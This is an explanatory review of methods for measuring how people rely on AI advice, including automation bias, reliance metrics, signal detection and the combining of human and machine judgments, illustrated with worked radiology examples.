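# Social science methods for evaluating the safety of joint human-AI decisions

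## Joint decisions by people and AI systems, and how they can go wrong

A joint decision is one whose outcome depends on both a person's judgment and an AI system's output. Testing the person or the AI system alone does not show how well the two will do together, so psychologists, economists, ethnographers and human factors engineers (who study how people work with machines) have developed ways to study the pair.

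A radiologist is checking a chest CT scan for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Software has already analysed the scan and either flagged it or left it unflagged. She sees this result on the same screen as the images and reports a clot or no clot. She and the software form a human-AI team because they interact while working on the same task. Some researchers dislike the word "team". *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on military uses of AI, quotes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who prefers "supertools" so that nobody mistakes the software for a colleague. The report's committee kept the word "team" but denied that it implies equal responsibility or authority.

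### Reliance and its errors

The radiologist relies on the software when she lets its flag determine what she writes. Reliance is observable behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Her reliance is appropriate if she follows the software when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following a wrong output when she could have done better without it. For example, the software flags a harmless blur that she would have recognised on her own, and she reports a clot. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output and making a worse decision as a result, as when she dismisses a flag on a real clot. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies AI in radiology, calls under-reliance "automation neglect" in Radiology Today.

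Agreement rates alone cannot show whether people were right to accept or reject an AI's advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists diagnosing pulmonary embolism with AI agreed with it on 97% of the scans it marked negative and 84% of those it marked positive. The radiologists may have rejected correct positives or accepted incorrect negatives, or the AI's positives may have been wrong more often than its negatives. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a clot, and the AI flags 19 of them along with 5% of the 980 clear scans, which is 49. The AI is then right on 95% of all scans, yet 49 of its 68 flags are false alarms, and a radiologist would be right to reject many of them. To tell which explanation is correct, a researcher needs a ground truth, meaning the answer that counts as correct when someone scores the decision. Follow-up imaging can supply one here, though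 an imperfect one if some patients never have a second scan.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong automated advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a radiologist makes a commission error if she reports a clot because the system wrongly flagged one, and an omission error if she misses a real clot because the system did not flag the scan.

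Automation bias concerns how a person reaches a decision, while over-reliance concerns how the decision turns out. Someone who copies every flag from the software without checking it shows automation bias even on a day when the software makes no mistakes. To an observer, this can look the same as good use of the tool. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents who changed their category for a mammogram after seeing AI output said it had pointed them to a finding they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than their own first judgment.

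Complacency is a drop in attention, as when the radiologist spends less time on unflagged scans after months in which nearly all of them were clear. She is complacent whether or not a scan shows a clot, but she makes an omission error only if there is a clot and she misses it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both, and reports that automation bias affects experts as well as novices.

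Two further terms, augmentation and complementarity, describe the pair's results over many cases. Suppose the radiologist alone reads 85 of 100 difficult scans correctly, and the software alone reads 92. If they read 90 correctly together, the software has helped her, which is called augmentation, but the hospital would still have done better on those scans by using the software alone. Complementarity means that the person and AI together do better than either alone, which here would require at least 93 correct readings. A study that compares doctors with AI only to doctors without it can find augmentation, but it can't show whether the pair did better than the AI alone.

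### Four ways to share the work

Instead of making a decision with an AI's advice, a person can review what the AI has already done. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) includes a scenario for 2035 in which AI drafts reports and radiologists validate them. The radiologists keep final accountability, and hospitals need fewer of them because each one gets through more work. A programmer who approves an AI agent's code is in much the same position.

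Another arrangement divides the cases, sending some scans to the AI alone, some to a radiologist and the rest to both. Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol favour this approach, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening used a milder version. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that an AI system scored mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work. The risk shifts to the sorting step, because a cancer scored 3 gets only one reader, even if a second would have seen it.

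Finally, in a human-AI ensemble, the person and the AI judge separately, and a fixed rule, such as a vote or a weighted average, combines their answers. If the radiologist puts the chance of a clot at 30% and the software's estimate is 80%, a plain average gives 55%. Because she never sees the software's output, she cannot over-rely on it, but she also cannot correct it, even if she knows that the suspicious shadow is an artefact of the scanner.

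### Why two good parts can make a bad pair

On 1,000 scans that each show a clot, the radiologist reading alone finds 900 of the clots, and the software finds 950. If she accepts every correct flag and reads the unflagged scans as well as she would have alone, she will catch nine in ten of the software's 50 misses, and the two together will miss only five clots. The estimate of five depends on both of those assumptions.

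Suppose instead that the absence of a flag reassures her, so she finds only half of the 50 unflagged clots, and that she dismisses one in ten of the 950 correct flags because she would have missed those clots on her own and does not believe the software. The pair now misses 120 clots (25 plus 95), whereas she missed 100 by herself. The hospital's diagnoses have become worse even though it bought a good product and neither party's solo score has changed.

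These numbers are invented, but the real radiologists also accepted negative results more readily than positive ones. The 50 clots that the software missed may be hard for her to see for the same reason, in which case she would catch fewer than nine in ten of them even with her full attention.

Skill measured alone does not carry over to joint decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when a simulated AI suggestion was wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, even after residents had categorised a breast image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to match a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

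The person also changes the AI's behaviour, at least when the AI is a chatbot and the doctor's opinion becomes part of its input. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), one prompt instructs the chatbot to ask whether the clinician wants to share an assessment before it starts an independent analysis. A doctor who shares one may get better advice, or the AI may repeat and endorse her mistake.

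The way people work with an AI system can also change over time. In the pulmonary embolism study, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI detected in the first year, about double the 16% that the overall agreement rate implies, so an evaluation from that year would not have described how they worked with the AI later. The National Academies committee stated that a team's performance is not an aggregate of individual performances. It judged that a human-AI team will outperform its members only if the people can predict what the AI will do, trust it to the right degree, decide accurately with its input and control it in time.

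Putting a human in the loop is therefore a weak safeguard. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that automation bias erodes the user's ability to control the system, which is a problem for any law that requires human oversight.

### Where these ideas come from

Concerns about people overseeing automated systems are much older than today's AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed operators in process plants and cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible, leaving operators to monitor the machine and do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Because skills decay without use, operators are out of practice when they have to take over in an emergency, which demands more skill than usual.

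People also have trouble monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. If a plant uses a computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear how a human monitor could know which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A radiologist who still reads every scan in full avoids the worst of these problems because she stays in practice. One who signs AI drafts all day, nearly all of them fine, is in a position close to the plant operator's.

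A tester can check whether such a reviewer is still paying attention by deliberately inserting wrong AI outputs, called seeded errors, and seeing whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge considered a related cure for inattention, artificially raising the rate of computer failures, but advised against it because the operator would stop trusting the system. That seems a good reason to use seeded errors sparingly in live work. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her argument to human factors engineering itself, whose standard remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can also worsen the problem they address.

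In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied this question in the laboratory, calling the problem automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a flight simulation in which students with an automated monitoring aid scored better overall than students without one, but missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for the unaided group. The aided students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

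Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation misuse, and its neglect disuse. They argued that false alarms commonly cause disuse, because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is (as with the 49 false flags out of 68). *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) illustrates misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. It illustrates disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, so the blame for a bad joint decision can lie with them rather than with the person who made it.

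Most of this work studies an operator and a machine, a unit that two anthropologists argued is too small. Lucy Suchman, in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), studied people struggling with a photocopier that had a computerised help system, and concluded that people treat a plan as one resource among several while they respond to the situation in front of them. Edwin Hutchins, in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), described how a navigation team on a navy ship works out the ship's position through a computation spread across several sailors, their instruments, their charts and their talk. On this view, the radiologist's decision also includes the worklist that moves flagged scans to the top, the colleague she telephones and the length of the queue. An experiment in a quiet room with a fixed set of scans leaves these out.

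### From operators to supervisors of AI

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) noted that developers train AI systems on people's judgments of what is good or bad, so the systems can learn the judges' consistent mistakes. One proposed remedy was debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct a strong judge's errors but make a weak judge's worse, and they offered this as an intuition for social scientists to test. Because machine learning in 2019 could not sustain such arguments, they suggested experiments in which people played the debaters as well as the judge.

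Language models can now produce the arguments themselves, but questions about the judge are still open. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks whether training should give more weight to confident raters, whether raters judge better after discussion, and whether people with AI assistance ignore it or follow it uncritically. It also covers human auditors who check AI systems for suspicious activity. These auditors may see work that is nearly all fine, with a rare and possibly catastrophic exception, which would be Bainbridge's vigilance problem with higher stakes.

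The call for social scientists has had a mixed reception. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Respondents broadly agreed that research with human subjects is valuable, but said it is limited by time, funding and access to participants. Technical researchers tended to value it less. The survey recruited mainly through one multidisciplinary conference, so the field as a whole may value this research even less than the respondents did.

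The methods that social scientists bring to a joint decision answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | Does the AI output change what people decide, and do they catch seeded errors? | Whether they behave the same way at work |
| Field trials and natural experiments | Do results improve when an organisation adopts the AI? | Which part of the work made the difference |
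| Ethnography | How do people fit the AI into their actual work? | How common the observed pattern is elsewhere |
| Accident and incident reports | By what steps did a joint decision fail? | How often such failures happen |
| Surveys, interviews and trust scales | What do people believe about the AI and about their own use of it? | What they do when the AI is wrong |
| Interaction records | What do people accept, edit or override, and does this change over time? | Whether they were right, unless there is a ground truth |

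## Measuring how far people rely on advice, and whether they should

To judge whether a radiologist relies too much on her software, a researcher needs to know the correct answer for each scan and the answer the radiologist would have given without it. Whether the researcher learns her unaided answer depends on when the radiologist sees the software's output.

### Before and after the advice

In a sequential protocol, a clinician reads a scan, records an answer, sees the software's output and then answers again. Psychologists first used this design to study advice between people, and they called the person who decides the "judge" and the person who gives advice the "advisor". In a concurrent protocol, the output is on the clinician's screen from the start, as it is in her normal work, and she answers once.

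In a concurrent study, a clinician sees the software's answer alongside the scan. Researchers can measure how accurate her final answers are and how often they match the software's, both when the software is right and when it is wrong. A comparison group without the software shows whether it changes accuracy on average. But when her answer on a particular scan matches the software's, researchers can't tell whether she followed it or would have given the same answer anyway.

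The sequential protocol records a person's answer before and after they see advice. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, used it in a trivia tournament for 23 experienced players working in teams. Each team agreed on a guess, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer, which was the only one that could earn points. Over 1,440 decisions, teams passed up a correct suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. With only the final answers, Gor and colleagues could have counted the mistakes but not separated these two kinds.

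Having people answer before they see the advice is also unnatural. Few radiologists have to commit to a reading before they can see an AI's flag, and committing first may change how they treat the flag.

### Counting the switches

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist and a software tool each label 200 scans "clot" or "no clot". For each scan, the radiologist answers, sees the software's answer and answers again.

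| Her first answer | Software's answer | Scans | What she does next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | Keeps her answer | 120 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Holds firm on 12, switches on 8 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches on 28, holds firm on 12 | 28 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Alone she is right on 140 scans (70%), and the software is right on 160 (80%). Together they also get 160, ten points better than she does alone and no better than the software, so this is augmentation and not complementarity. On the 20 scans that both get wrong, good reliance can't help, which caps the pair at 90%. (Real teams occasionally beat this kind of cap by talking: Gor and colleagues' players found the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor the AI had it at first.)

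Four measures summarise what she did, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for all of them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced the last two, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*.

| Measure | Formula | In the example | If she held firm on 16 of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 176 ÷ 200 = 0.88 | 172 ÷ 200 = 0.86 |
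| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the two first disagreed | 36 ÷ 60 = 0.60 | 32 ÷ 60 = 0.53 |
| RAIR | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70 | 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70 |
| RSR | Refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where only the person was right at first | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80 |
| Final accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all cases | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% | 164 ÷ 200 = 82% |

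If her RSR rises to 0.80, the four extra scans she gets right make the pair more accurate than the software alone, which is complementarity. Her rate of agreement with the software drops from 88% to 86%, so a hospital that tracked agreement to measure adoption of the tool would mistake this improvement for a small setback.

In the original example, her 36 switches could have included all 20 scans where the software was wrong and she was right. The pair would then have scored 68%, worse than she did alone. If all 36 switches had been to correct advice, the pair would have scored 88%. The agreement rate and the switch fraction are the same in both cases.

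Looking separately at the scans where the software was wrong helps, but a concurrent study can still mislead. The software is wrong on 40 scans, and her final answer matches it on 28 of them. She had made the same mistake by herself on 20 of those 28, so the software misled her on eight, but a concurrent study can make all 28 look like over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case where the person and the AI first agreed, because such cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They add that it matters ethically whether an AI led someone into an error or the person would have made it anyway.

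When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If she first estimates a 30% chance of a clot, sees the software's estimate of 80% and settles on 50%, she has moved 20 of the 50 points towards the advice, a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate. The formula also ignores direction, so she would still score 0.4 if she reacted to the software's 80% by dropping to 10%. Like the agreement rate, the weight doesn't show whether changing her estimate was a good idea.

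In real data, people also change answers that the AI agreed with. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, had 259 primary care physicians and medical students diagnose 21 images of eardrums. The participants then diagnosed the same images in a new order, this time with the output of a fake AI that was right on 18 of them. The published counts work out at a RAIR of 0.51 and an RSR of 0.46. In a further 284 cases, the participant and the AI were both right, and the participant's second answer was wrong. Neither score includes these cases. The AI had not recommended those wrong answers, so some of the apparent reliance in the study is probably also just people having second thoughts about a difficult image. A control group that answered twice without advice would show how much. (The counts also imply a final accuracy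 of 70%, whereas the paper reports 75%, so at least one of its figures is off.)

Leaving out cases where the AI agrees with people can also hide its influence on them. In the trivia tournament, when one AI teammate repeated a team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%.

### Telling good advice from bad, or just being readier to take it

Schemmer and colleagues tried out RAIR and RSR on 199 people who sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on half. Without explanations, people had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%, which means they switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time. These figures suggest that people could hardly tell right advice from wrong and were just reluctant to switch, although the paper concludes that they could recognise wrong advice to a high degree.

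Signal detection theory separates these two things. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it by treating correct advice as the signal. Accepting correct advice is then a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. On the 60 scans where the radiologist and the software disagree, her hit rate H is her RAIR, 0.70, and her false alarm rate F is one minus her RSR, 0.40. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations:

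sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.52 − (−0.25) ≈ 0.78

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] ≈ −0.14

Sensitivity measures how well a person can tell right advice from wrong, and a value of zero means they can't. The criterion measures how readily they accept advice, whatever its quality, and a negative value means they lean towards accepting it.

Suppose a manager tells her to be more sceptical, and she raises her RSR from 0.60 to 0.80 only by becoming warier, with no change in her sensitivity. Under the standard model, which assumes normal curves of equal width, she would then accept correct advice on only 19 of the 40 scans instead of 28. Rejecting wrong advice more often would gain her four correct answers, but she would lose nine by rejecting correct advice, and the pair's accuracy would fall to 77.5%. To reach the 82% in the table, she would have to raise her RSR to 0.80 while still accepting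 correct advice on 28 scans, which takes a sensitivity of about 1.37.

She could also improve by becoming less sceptical. With the same sensitivity of 0.78, she does best by accepting right advice on about 36 of the 40 scans and rejecting wrong advice on about six of the 20. The pair then gets 162 right, or 81%, even though her RSR has halved. *Beyond AI advice* reports the same pattern from its model, in which leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

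Many attempts to improve reliance may only shift the criterion, meaning how readily people accept advice in general. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. This would be expected if examples made people more willing to accept advice whether or not it was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people got better at spotting errors.

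*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two designs can produce the same accuracy and the same agreement with the AI even when their users have different criteria, meaning that they require different amounts of evidence before they decide. It found that expertise in the subject did not protect people from this shift in criterion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) extends signal detection to people who monitor AI systems for signs of trouble. A supervisor who misses the relevant cues through inattention or poor training has low sensitivity, and telling her to be more careful will mostly produce false alarms.

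All these scores need plenty of wrong advice, which a good AI rarely gives. An RSR of 0.60 from 20 scans has a margin of error of about ±0.21, so the rise to 0.80 in the example could easily be due to chance. *Interacting with fallible AI* handles this shortage of wrong advice with a Bayesian model, which estimates how uncertain each person's sensitivity and criterion are instead of giving single values. It also adds 0.5 to every count, because z has no finite value when someone accepts all the wrong advice or none of it.

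### What the mistakes cost

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the same two problems by how much each lowers the score. They compare the real person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's unaided answer and the AI's answer, and always picks whichever answer has the higher expected score.

The calculation starts from a baseline, the better score of always following the person and always following the AI, which in the example is the software's 80%. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score, which is 90% if the scans contain enough information to settle every disagreement. The third figure is what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does. The radiologist followed it on 36 of the 60 disputed scans, so the ideal decision-maker would follow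 it on 36 disputed scans where it is right and score 88%.

The drop from 90% to 88% is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI at the wrong rate. The drop from 88% to the radiologist's actual 80% is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong scans. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark, here ten points, which gives 0.2 and 0.8. So the hospital should work on helping her see which of the software's answers to doubt, much more than on changing how often she follows it.

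If her RSR rises to 0.80, both losses become 0.4. She is much better at choosing when to switch, but she now switches too rarely, 32 times instead of the ideal 40.

Here "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" describe how often a person follows advice overall, whereas Schemmer applies the terms to single cases. The radiologist in the original example follows the software on 60% of disputed scans when the ideal is 67%, so by this definition she under-relies, even though she followed wrong advice eight times.

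Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of three earlier experiments changed how each should be interpreted. Bansal and colleagues had given people AI help with law school admission questions and suspected that explanations failed to improve performance because they led to over-reliance. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using their answers. Researchers can't learn much about complementarity from such an experiment, however well people rely on the AI.

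The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, compared the two protocols by asking participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, while others answered before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. A study that has people answer first may therefore give too favourable a picture of how often people would follow the AI in a workplace that shows its output from the start.

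The framework assumes that the person picks either her own answer or the AI's, so it does not fit tasks where the final estimate can fall between the two. It also does not show whether a discrimination loss comes from misjudging the AI or from misjudging oneself, and these problems call for different remedies.

### Twenty-two studies and three definitions

Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it from behaviour, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, and found three competing views of what appropriate reliance is.

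Ten studies took what the review calls the traditional view, examining the AI's answer and the person's final answer but not what the person thought first. Another ten took Schemmer and colleagues' view and used RAIR, RSR or both. Two took the "dominance" view developed by Cabitza and colleagues, in which researchers sort cases into all eight combinations of right and wrong first answer, advice and final answer, and consider whether the AI's influence was good or bad. Hedman and colleagues used this view for the eardrum study. Its labels are confusing, because a switch from a wrong answer to right advice is called "beneficial over-reliance".

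The choice of definition can change a headline figure several times over. On the traditional view, the radiologist over-relied on 28 of the 40 scans where the software was wrong, or 70%. Counting only the cases where she had been right at first gives 8 out of 20, or 40%. The review's own appendix divides those eight by all 60 disagreements, which gives 13%. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates across studies has to check what each one divided by. (The same appendix prints the weight of advice upside down.)

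The evidence is also narrow. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Twenty used a sequential protocol, the arrangement least common in workplaces, and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. Most tasks had a fixed right answer, and participants could only accept or reject the advice. It's unclear how to compute RAIR for a chatbot's draft report that is mostly right, or for an AI agent's work over many steps. The studies examined under-reliance less than over-reliance, and few followed people long enough to see their habits change.

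Most of the studies also asked people about trust, confidence or similar attitudes, but the answers only weakly predict reliance. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports a correlation of 0.35 between trust and following the AI's advice among people who had first disagreed with it.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

A person who knows that an adviser is usually right, and who can't spot the exceptions, does best to follow its advice every time. This will sometimes lead her into a mistake, and a score that counts those mistakes against her penalises a sensible policy.

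Schemmer and colleagues accept that if an AI's errors had no pattern and nobody could detect them, people should always follow the AI when it is better than they are on average and never when it is worse. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), who studied how an AI system's stated accuracy affects reliance, define appropriate reliance partly by whether the system is more accurate than people in a given situation. Fok and Weld, whom Guo and colleagues cite, distinguish outcome-graded reliance, judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, judged by whether following the advice had the better expected result.

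RAIR and RSR are based on outcomes, so the objection applies to them. If the 60 disputed scans gave no clue about who was right, the radiologist would do best to follow the software on all of them. Her RSR would then be zero, even though she and the software would together score 80%, the most they could expect.

Usually there are some clues. Suppose that 15 of the disputed scans are blurred because the patient moved, and that on these she is right 12 times and the software three. On the other 45, the software is right 37 times and she is right eight times. If nothing else distinguishes the scans, she should trust herself on the blurred ones and the software on the rest. The pair would get 169 of the 200 right, or 84.5%. She would still follow wrong advice on eight scans, as many as in the original example, so her RSR would still be 0.60. Judged by outcome, this is over-reliance, but she could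 not have known which eight to reject. Her RAIR would be 0.93 instead of 0.70, so the original radiologist's failing was that she rejected too much good advice.

The decision-theoretic measure can answer the objection because its ideal decision-maker has only the information that was available. Lowering the benchmark from 90%, which assumed that the scans revealed everything, to 84.5% raises the original radiologist's reliance loss from 0.2 to 0.64 and reduces her discrimination loss from 0.8 to 0.36. Her reliance loss is now the larger of the two, so the hospital should encourage her to follow the software more often. Since the true benchmark is hard to know, Guo and colleagues calculate one version that is too high and another, based on groups of similar cases, that is too low. They report that their conclusions about the three experiments held under both.

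Signal detection theory also allows for some deference. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best strategy is to use two thresholds. The radiologist should accept weaker evidence of a clot when the software has flagged the scan and require stronger evidence when it hasn't. But she still has to look at the scan to get her own evidence, so this result doesn't justify copying the flag. A good overall record doesn't justify following the software on every scan either. The software is right on 80% of all the scans, but on only three of the 15 blurred scans where she disagrees with it.

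## When a combination of people and machines can beat its best member

Even a radiologist who always knew when to trust her software would do no better than the software alone if it never made a mistake that she would have avoided. In the 200-scan example, complementarity was possible only because she was right on 20 scans that the software got wrong. How much a pair can gain depends on how accurate each member is and how often they make the same mistakes.

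### The best mix of two estimates

The mathematics of combining judgments is easiest when the answer is a number. Economists worked it out for forecasts. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) credits Reid (1968, 1969) and Bates and Granger (1969) with the first general model.

Suppose the radiologist and her software each measure the width of a lung nodule. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Her errors have a standard deviation of s_h and the software's have a standard deviation of s_a. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. If her measurement gets a weight of w and the software's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error (its average squared size) is

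V(w) = w²s_h² + (1 − w)²s_a² + 2w(1 − w) × r × s_h × s_a

The best weight is the one where the slope of this curve is zero. *Combination of Forecasts*, a university teaching note, goes through the algebra, which gives

w* = (s_a² − r × s_h × s_a) ÷ (s_h² + s_a² − 2r × s_h × s_a)

The denominator of this fraction is the variance of the difference between the two measurements, so it is positive. The numerator is positive, and the radiologist's measurement gets a positive weight, only if r is less than s_a/s_h. This ratio is below 1 when the software is the more accurate of the two. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, gives the same condition for any two unbiased forecasts.

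To see why, imagine that the hospital starts with the software alone and then gives the radiologist's judgment a small weight. This removes some of the software's error, in proportion to s_a, and adds the part of her error that is correlated with it, in proportion to r × s_h. The rest of her error hardly matters, because its effect depends on the square of the small weight. Including her judgment therefore reduces the overall error only if r × s_h is less than s_a.

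Let the software's standard deviation be 1 mm and hers 2 mm. The software alone then has a variance of 1.

| Correlation r | Her best weight | Variance of the best mix | Variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

If the radiologist's errors are uncorrelated with the software's, she still improves the result when her estimate gets a fifth of the weight, even though she is less accurate. A plain average is worse than the software alone in every row. At a correlation of 0.5, which equals s_a/s_h, including her estimate no longer improves the result.

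When the correlation between their errors is above 0.5, her measurement gets a negative weight. If the software measures 10 mm and she measures 13 mm, the best estimate at r = 0.8 is 9 mm, which is even further from her measurement than the software's is. She tends to make the same errors as the software, but larger, so her measurement shows whether the software's is probably too high or too low. A hospital would struggle to explain the negative weight to her, and using it would backfire if the correlation turned out to be lower than the hospital thought.

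### Categories and confidence

Most diagnoses are categories rather than measurements. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied categorical judgments by having 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. The participants rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same 4,800 images and gave a probability for every category.

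The Bayesian model assumes that each judge, human or machine, has a hidden score for every category on every image. The true category tends to get a higher score than the others, and the gap is bigger for more accurate judges. Two judges' scores are correlated. A network outputs all its scores, but a person reports only which category she chose and roughly how high its score was. The model learns these relationships from images with known answers. Given two judges' responses to a new image, it infers the category that most probably produced them.

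The correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Combining a person with a network therefore had more potential benefit than combining two people or two networks. Adding a network to a person could help more than adding a second person, even when the network was less accurate than people.

Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" in an unusual way, to mean that a person paired with a network beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks. That comparison is useful to a hospital that could buy a second AI product instead of paying a radiologist. They found that the mixed pair does better than both only when the person and the network have fairly similar accuracy.

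Applying their correlations to the nodule example shows why. If one program's error has a variance of 1, averaging two equally accurate programs with a correlation of 0.7 lowers the variance to 0.85. The radiologist's error has twice the software's standard deviation and a correlation of 0.4 with the software's, so adding her lowers the variance only to 0.99, and a second program would help more. If she were as accurate as the software, adding her would lower the variance to 0.70. She is the better partner as long as her standard deviation is less than about 1.27 times the software's.

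Confidence ratings also raised accuracy substantially. On the most distorted images, a simple version of the model that combined only a person's and a network's answers was right 63.6% of the time. This rose to 68.6% with the person's confidence, 70.7% with the network's and 72.2% with both. Confidence helps because it shows which answer to believe when the two disagree about an image.

A judge is calibrated if the answers she gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The judges in a combination don't have to be calibrated, as long as someone has checked how often their answers at each confidence level are right and can adjust for it. But Steyvers and colleagues had too few answers from each participant to do this for each person separately, so their model treats a "medium" confidence rating from a cautious person the same as one from a brash person.

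### Sending each case to one judge

A hospital can send each scan to either the software or the radiologist, depending on which is more likely to be right about it, instead of combining their answers. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. The software estimates its own chance of being right and the radiologist's, and passes the scan to her if her chance is higher.

In the example of 200 scans, if she handled every blurred scan and the software handled the rest, together they would also get 169 right, nine more than the software alone. This is complementarity, even though neither has access to the other's answer.

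A deferral rule depends heavily on the software's calibration. If the software also reports 95% confidence on blurred scans, it will keep them all, including those it gets wrong. The rule also treats the radiologist's accuracy as fixed, but a radiologist who gets only blurred scans may not read them as well as she did when they were one in ten of her cases.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In most workplaces, the person sees the AI's answer and decides how to combine it with her own. To do this well, she has to judge how much of the AI's evidence is new to her. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating related sources as independent. For example, a person may count the AI's agreement as separate confirmation when both relied on the same evidence.

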